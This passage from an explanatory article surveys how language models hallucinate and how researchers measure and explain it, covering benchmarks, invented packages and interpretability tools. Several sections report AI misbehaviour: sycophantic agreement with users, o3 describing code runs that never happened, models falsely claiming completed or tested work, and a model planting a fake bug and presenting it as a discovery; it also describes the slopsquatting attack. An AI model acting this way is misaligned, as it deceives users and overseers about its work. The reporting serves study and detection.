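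The abstract's figure of a 39-fold growth in degradation has a similar problem. It corresponds to a comparison on biographies, where the error rate rose by a relative 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its error rate could not have risen by more than a relative 11%.

The evidence on consecutive claims is better. Chakrabarti found that in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose steadily with model size, reaching 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. So the larger model makes unsupported claims less often, but each one is a stronger sign that the next claim will be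 unsupported too.

Errors could cluster like this without causing one another. A biography may begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, and two neighbouring claims may be about the same obscure episode. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by looking only at responses that mix supported and unsupported claims, and then tries an intervention. A stronger model from the same family processed each answer as the weaker model wrote it. Where the two models' predictions differed sharply, the procedure lowered the probability of candidate tokens on which the difference was unusual, while keeping the average difference constant. Across six models, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74%. Applying it only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the errors in that next claim.

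This is evidence that what happens after a first error affects later errors. But the procedure consults a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, not as a usable remedy. No human checked a sample of Claude's labels. The study also excludes chains of thought, summaries and code, so it can't settle whether errors snowball in the same way when a large reasoning model works through a long calculation. *Hallucinate at the last in long response generation* (2025), a case study Chakrabarti cites, describes a parallel in summaries of long documents, which become less faithful to the source as they go on.

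For a reader, the practical consequence is that one false claim in a long answer is a good reason to check the next few.

### Agreement with a false premise

A model can also build on a false statement from the user. Suppose somebody asks, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" He won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. A model may answer correctly when asked "What did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for?" but respond to the first question by explaining at length why relativity impressed the committee. Such an error is a semantic illusion, since the model gives the right answer when the question is worded differently.

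Researchers call the general tendency sycophancy. An IEEE Spectrum article on the release of GPT-5 describes it as telling users whatever they want to hear, and reports that it has encouraged some people in their delusions. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training on human feedback. Human feedback could have this effect because people who rate answers may prefer the ones that agree with them. The models in the study are several generations old, so the finding is better evidence of a cause than of how often current models are sycophantic.

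This kind of error can be traced to a false premise in the user's own question, but the premise is hard to spot because the user already believes it. Asking again in neutral words, without the premise, is a better test than asking "Are you sure?", because a model that tends to agree may also withdraw a correct answer when the user sounds doubtful.

### Reports of work that never happened

Many systems can now run programs, search the web and edit files, and they finish with a message describing what they did. That message is also generated text, and it can describe actions that never took place. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often did this. The model had no tool for running code, but its replies described running Python programs, in one case on a laptop of its own. When users challenged such claims, it often generated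 further justifications for them.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a simple test that revealed a related failure. The company took prompts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and removed all the images. The right response is to point out that there is no chart. OpenAI reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Graders don't need to know the correct answers, because any confident description of a missing chart is unsupported. But a user whose image failed to upload may not know that it is missing, and the answer would look like any other.

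OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident, because training rewards them for it. If a grader sees only the final message, "all tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not the model ran the tests. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about guessing.

OpenAI's own tests show further improvement in 2026. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports, and counted false statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification and work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another, the task normally required a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol's final message omitted this ten times as often as Astra's. On slightly updated versions of the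 two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times those of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family.

Users cannot work out from these ratios how often to expect a false report, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also cautions that the rates on its coding test do not represent ordinary use. It ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage this behaviour.

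The company separately simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks and labelled the models' conduct. It gave low-severity flags to 14.8% of GPT-6 Sol's tasks, compared with 19.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The flags cover many kinds of misconduct, but deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most.

Anyone with the log can easily expose a false report of completed work. For example, a report that the tests passed is false if the log contains no command that ran them. But the log may be very long, and some products show the user only the final message. Without the log, the user has to inspect the result, such as by opening the file or running the tests.

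### Invented software packages

Code often depends on packages, ready-made software that programmers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes write code that refers to nonexistent packages. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens in a 2025 USENIX Security conference paper, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models were invented.

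Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The invented share ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly available model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading models. The best commercial models had hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo already had a rate of 3.59% in the original study. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make these rates too low.

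Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, and the correction shows how hard it is to count even this kind of error. The largest part of the correction involved code that was correct. A Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it (the module "yaml" comes from the package PyYAML), and the earlier method counted many such module names as invented.

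Many of the package names that were actually invented seem to extend a naming pattern. For example, models refer to "@ember/service" as a separate package because many npm packages have names of that form, but Ember ships this module only inside its main package. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov found that 54 of these were one edit away from the name of a real package, so a programmer reading the code could easily miss them.

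Hallucination rates also depend on the type of request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models hallucinated on 0–10% of routine coding prompts and 40–73% of prompts written to elicit invented names.

An invented package should be the easiest of these errors to catch, because it isn't in the registry and can't be installed, unless an attacker has registered its name. In this attack, known as slopsquatting, someone picks a name that models tend to invent and publishes malicious software under it. The installation then succeeds, and checking that the package exists gives false reassurance. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check based on the package's name and registry details. They report that a hand-written rule using two features did as well as their trained classifier.

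Such registrations appear to be uncommon so far. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names, and within about six months someone had registered real packages under 25 of them. At least one package contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless or the work of researchers protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

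## How often current models err and what the rates mean

In 2025, researchers reported error rates of 81%, 44% and 4.8% for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The rates are compatible because they measure different things. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports the 81% rate, from a test of expert knowledge. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5 did not answer correctly, which include those it declined to answer. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 44% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. OpenAI found at least one factual error in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT use, when the model reasoned before answering and could search the web.

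Anyone comparing two error rates therefore needs to know what the questions were, whether the model could search, and what the testers divided the errors by.

### Three measures from one test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the AA-Omniscience test from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The tested model has no search tool or documents, and the testers tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

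A second model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

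$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The index deducts a point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

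In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index, at 20. The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37 of every 100 questions wrongly. It abstained or was partially correct on the other 6. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which here is 37 of 43, or about 86%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a rate of 85.53% for a slightly lower reasoning setting. Of the 94 answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 39% were wrong.

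An "86% hallucination rate" does not mean that 86% of the model's answers are false. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, mistakenly defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. Yet it reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under its definition, that model's correct and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

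The hallucination rate and the index can also rank two models in opposite orders. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. For every 100 questions, it gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, so its index was about −6. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was more than three times as high, but its index was 20 because it was right more often than wrong. GPT-5.5 would be the better choice for answering questions from memory. Haiku might be better in a system that can pass a question to a search tool whenever the model abstains.

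### The leaderboard in November 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that models had largely mastered, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The table shows the top three models on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) as of 1 November. The company now calls the index the "net score".

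| Model | Net score | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59 | about 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66 | at most 18 | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | about 22 | about 69% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. For Opus 5.5 they are upper limits, because its most accurate setting, at 66%, is not the one that scored 48. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the new model overtook Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, so this ranking may have changed too.

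Carbon and Fable 5.1 are only eight points apart, but Fable 5.1 gives more right answers and over four times as many wrong ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of just 4%. Argon's net score is not in the top three, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

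The old question set is better for comparison with the November 2025 launch. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top index, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The top index had reached 33 by April 2026, and in mid-September Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 44. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 57% and then to 67%.

Neither prior exposure to the questions nor a change in grading seems large enough to explain this rise, though exposure could account for some of it. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions at launch, but a model that started at 39% and memorised all 600 would gain only about six points. The company also changed the grading model in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models then moved by less than a point on its general index, though AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index and its scores may have moved more.

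On difficult questions answered from memory, then, the best models now give far more right answers than they did a year ago, and fewer wrong ones. The trend does not show that models in general have become readier to abstain. On the old questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave 36 right answers and about 31 wrong ones per hundred, with a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.1 gave 67 right and about 24 wrong, so its rate was about 73%. It made fewer errors because it knew more, even though it was more likely to answer wrongly when it didn't know. (The questions it still missed were probably harder, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.)

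Google's models improved in the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50% in April, and Carbon now has a rate of 11%. The change in questions probably explains little of that drop, because Fable 5.1's rate barely changed between the two versions of the question set.

### Recall, summaries and research with search

SimpleQA Verified also tests recall without search, but its questions are closer to general trivia. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, built it by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and correcting faulty labels. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts the same model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience 14 points above the previous leader's 39%, or about 53%. Its index was 13, so it gave about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions.

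Haas and colleagues rank models by F1, which is twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. A guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For a model with an F1 of 72%, the threshold is 36%. A guess therefore needs a lower chance of being right to raise F1 than to raise the AA-Omniscience index, where the threshold is 50%.

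Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, tests how faithfully models summarise a document. It asks them to use only the text provided, and a detection model decides whether the text supports each summary. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on Vectara's leaderboard of 16 October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. A month later Vectara switched to longer and more difficult documents, and several leading models, including GPT-5, had rates above 10%. Rates below 1% on short, easy documents therefore did not carry over to long ones. Neither version of the test counts information that a summary leaves out.

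Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to resemble research more closely. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and code, and asks follow-up questions after each one. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and the graders check whether the source exists and supports the claim. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search.

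Search therefore helped a great deal, but the cited sources still did not support many of the claims. Some of those claims may be true, but a lawyer who has to cite authority for a point would still count them as failures, while someone who only wants the answer might not.

OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for GPT-5 comes closest to measuring ordinary use, because the prompts resemble what ChatGPT users ask. Its predecessor, o3, had a rate of 22%. Both rates are the share of responses with at least one error, so they depend on how long the responses are. If a typical response contained 20 claims and errors were independent, a 4.8% rate per response would mean that about 0.25% of claims were wrong. OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the grading itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the conversations are private.

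A model with good factual scores may still do badly on another kind of error. The DeepLearning.AI article on GPT-5.5 also reports a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested finished products instead of models on their own. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

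They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. That figure includes answers whose facts were right, although it is often quoted as an error rate. The most common fault was sourcing, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of responses. The figure closest to a factual error rate is the 20% of responses with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

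Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. Poor sourcing is a serious fault for a reader who wants to trace a claim back to a news report, but the 76% figure does not mean that three quarters of Gemini's answers were false.

The journalists collected the responses in mid-2025 from the free versions of the products, so the figures describe models that are now several generations old. The share of responses that the BBC rated as having a significant problem had already fallen, from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the larger study. News questions are also unusually hard for a model to answer from memory, because the facts may have changed since its training. The assistant has to identify when a search is needed and then choose a reliable, recent page.

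### From a test score to daily use

Most everyday questions are easier than the ones in this test, so a person who uses Fable 5.1 at work should not expect 22 wrong answers per hundred. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough. The 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. The average error rate therefore depends partly on how hard the designers chose to make the questions.

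Other differences make daily use riskier than the test. Users seldom tell a chatbot that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. They may also include a false premise in a question, or ask for a long report in which a single error is hard to find. The overall ranking may not hold for a particular field. At the November 2025 launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement.

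Graders also make mistakes, and their rules can be arbitrary. One example in the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published asks for a version of NumPy, a Python package. The correct answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, although that answer is closer to incomplete than invented. The grader must also accept "100.2 million" when the correct answer is "100 million", but give only partial credit to "28.1 million" when the correct answer is "28". Such cases matter more as models improve. If a grader wrongly failed one in a hundred of Carbon's correct answers, that would account for about 0.6 of Carbon's roughly 5 errors per hundred questions.

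A leaderboard can't show how much an error matters to a particular user. A wrong version number may lose a programmer a few minutes and a wrong filing deadline may lose someone a court case, but the net score subtracts one point for either. For someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% likely to be right, the matching penalty is nine points per error, which would give Carbon a score of roughly 18 and Fable 5.1 roughly −130. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would lead 68 to 59.

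## What researchers can explain from a model's internal workings

Error rates describe thousands of answers, so to explain a single wrong one, researchers have to look at what the model computed while producing it. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by describing a network's calculations in terms people can follow. The field has produced a fairly good account of why one chatbot sometimes answers a question it should decline, but most of what happens inside a large model is still unexplained.

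### Why the parameters explain so little

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the rule that produced the output and can usually find it. A language model's developers choose the network's structure and its training data, but training sets the parameters, so nobody wrote the rules inside the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about its 2025 research, that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

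The basic parts of the network are neurons, units that each hold a single number while the model processes a token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as typically polysemantic, which means that one neuron takes part in many unrelated functions. This makes the model's parameters harder to read. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron.

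Suppose a tiny network has two units and must represent three subjects. It could use the values (1, 0) for boats, (−0.5, 0.87) for trains and (−0.5, −0.87) for weddings. The first unit is involved in all three subjects, and a value of −0.5 on that unit alone could mean trains or weddings, but the two values together identify the subject. They can also represent a wedding on a train, by adding the values for trains and weddings to get (−1, 0). But a text about all three subjects gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them, so the scheme works only if few subjects come up at once.

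Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that the concepts people can recognise in a model's activity are typically combinations of extremely many neurons. Inspecting neurons one at a time therefore reveals little about what the model represents.

### Separating activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity x at one point in the network, which is a long list of numbers for each token. The autoencoder converts x into an even longer list f of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

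$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two.

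In the tiny network, equal amounts of boats, trains and weddings cancel out, so the values (1, 0) could mean either "boats" or "two parts boats, one part trains, one part weddings". The second term in the training objective pushes the autoencoder towards the shorter description.

Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the passages on which it is most active, so a feature that responds to passages about Texas becomes the "Texas" feature. They can then test the label by raising or lowering the feature's strength inside the language model and seeing whether the output changes as they would expect. The label is still a human interpretation, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal activity is always incomplete.

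### Tracing which features led to an output

A list of active features does not reveal which of them led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Their method, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces, produces an attribution graph in five steps:

1. **Build a substitute model.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to do the neurons' work and can take their place. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
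2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. They also add "error nodes", which make up the difference wherever the substitute's activity departs from the original's.
3. **Calculate the influences.** With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its strength multiplied by the weight that connects them.
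4. **Simplify the graph.** They remove features that contributed little to the output and group the rest by meaning.
5. **Test the result on the original model.** They suppress or strengthen a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

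### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to hallucination. They gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it as a question in a chat, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activated this group, which suggests that the model declines by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group further, and they also seemed to be active by default whenever a name came up. A question about Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

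Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chat format adds 3 to the "can't answer" total and an unfamiliar name adds 2. Batkin's total is 5, so the model declines. Jordan's name adds nothing and activates known-answer features that subtract 6, so the total is −3 and the model answers.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly:

- When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. One of its answers was chess.
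- When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they activated the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question, it did not decline, contrary to what they had expected.

They also had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to their normal strength to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

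The same circuit helps explain a hallucination that occurred without tampering. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough on the Karpathy question, Haiku declined to answer.

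A language model has no index of the facts it knows, and Haiku seems to have used the familiarity of Karpathy's name as a rough substitute. This works well for Jordan, whose sport is as famous as he is, but badly for someone whose name is familiar but whose publications are not.

This explains why the model answered at all, which researchers cannot explain for most hallucinations. It explains less well why the model gave that particular title. Lindsey and colleagues describe the title as a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is famous in that field, but they do not trace how the model arrived at it. The mechanism may also not account for other hallucinations. "PGGB" is not a familiar name, so a model that declined by default should have declined to expand it, but three newer chatbots invented an expansion.

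Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. They trained the autoencoders on a pretrained model, but changing these features also changed how readily the chat version declined to answer. They infer that post-training used a mechanism that already existed after pretraining. The features also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the entity to the position where the model produces its answer. Recognition therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and which facts it can use when it does.

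*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons instead of features. It reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict reliably when it will hallucinate. Intervening on these neurons changed the model's tendency to over-comply with requests. The same neurons were already predictive before post-training.

Superposition makes this result somewhat surprising, but each of these neurons may have many other functions, and 0.1% of a million neurons is still a thousand. A neuron can also predict errors without causing them. The interventions provide evidence that the cause is excessive compliance, which leads to invented answers only on some questions. This fits the Haiku findings reasonably well, since in both cases the error begins when the model answers a question it should have declined.

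### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so nobody should expect the method to explain a quarter of the errors that users encounter. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

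Some of the gaps come from the substitute model. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so any part of the calculation that passes through them stays unexplained. The substitute copies its attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can't show why the original drew on one earlier word and not another. The substitute can also produce the same output by a different route. If the original works in two steps and the transcoder has learned a one-step shortcut, the graph will contain a path that the original never used.

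Researchers intervene on the original model to try to catch such mistakes, but some of these tests are weaker than they look. The way the changes are made guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the graph, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Two medical examples show the difference between an informative graph and an unclear one. In one, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. In the other, a man had fatigue and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good question for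 distinguishing heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared the two diagnoses or reached the question some other way.

Others can now check this kind of work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended it, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. An open software package, *circuit-tracer*, draws attribution graphs for any model that has suitable transcoders. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

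### Words that a model is disposed to produce

In July 2026 the same group at Anthropic published a much cheaper way to read a model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that disposes a model to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. It rests on one average for each layer of the network:

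$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here h with subscripts ℓ and t is the activity at layer ℓ while the model processes token t. The fraction measures how much a small change in that activity alters the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read new activity, they multiply it by J and apply the model's last step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity, on average, makes the model more likely to produce.

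For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

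This could help researchers locate certain errors. If a model answered "6" to the spider question and the list contained "ant", a researcher would know that the model had got the animal wrong, not the number of legs. The list would not explain why the model had identified the animal as an ant. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified what brings a concept into this part of the model's activity.

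The tool may be more useful for detecting false reports of completed work. In one session, Anthropic's model failed to find a bug in some code, so it planted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The list contained "panic" when the model changed its approach, and "fake" before the model's text mentioned deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether such concepts affect what a model reports. They gave transcripts of 27 similar cases to Haiku 4.5 and asked it for a progress summary. An automated grader scored its dishonesty at an average of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the model to write about honesty and similar principles whenever someone asked it to reflect. Its score fell to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When they removed 176 components related to ethics and reflection from its activity, the score rose to 0.22. These concepts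 seem to have caused most of the improvement, though an average over 27 cases does not explain any one summary.

The evidence is less clear for ordinary factual errors. The activity that the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues class one-step factual recall among the "automatic" tasks that can proceed without it. Yet when they suppressed this activity in Sonnet 4.5, its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, perhaps because the options include the right answer. The researchers say they can't predict whether a given task will depend on this activity. The list might therefore show no sign of an error such as a wrong birthday.

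The lens also reads only single tokens. A phrase such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would appear as separate words at best, with nothing to show they belonged together. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

Anthropic invited other scientists to comment on the method. The *External commentary* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on an openly available model. Most of the paper is a comparison with theories of human consciousness, which has no bearing on whether the lens can explain an error.

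### Whole models or narrower aims

Researchers disagree about whether this work will ever produce a useful account of a whole model. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for one, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team has turned to narrower problems. Curiosity-driven research can drift into unproductive side questions, so the team now checks its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a practical safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

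One reason is that simple methods have sometimes done better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's internal activity worked better than complex techniques. Nanda also told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity.

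Nanda also doubts that complete understanding is achievable. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast in July 2025, reports the hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be good enough if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that would still miss about a fifth of the concepts, possibly including the cause of a particular error.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* takes the opposing view and defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. It also points to progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network, including work on circuit sparsity, which aims for networks with few connections to trace. A forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how the pragmatic approach measures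 success. It argues that because interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, research survives if it improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A probe that flags doubtful answers could pass a proxy task without giving any reason for the doubt. That would satisfy someone who wants a warning, but not someone who wants to know why the model gave the answer. The two approaches also depend on each other more than the argument suggests. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a simple tool such as a probe can often test a hypothesis, but that forming the hypothesis is usually the hard part. A researcher could have guessed that familiar names matter to hallucination, but tracing the circuit revealed that Haiku declines by default and answers only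 when something suppresses the refusal.

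## Whether a model's own explanations are accurate

A user can ask a model to explain its answer and get a response within seconds, but the explanation may not match what the model computed. Researchers may need hours to trace how a model answered one short prompt.

Anthropic's researchers compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it said it had done so. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that this mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had no such guide for doing sums internally and developed its own method.

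Haiku's explanation is plausible because it describes a correct method for getting 95, but it isn't faithful, because the model used a different method. A reader can judge from the text whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

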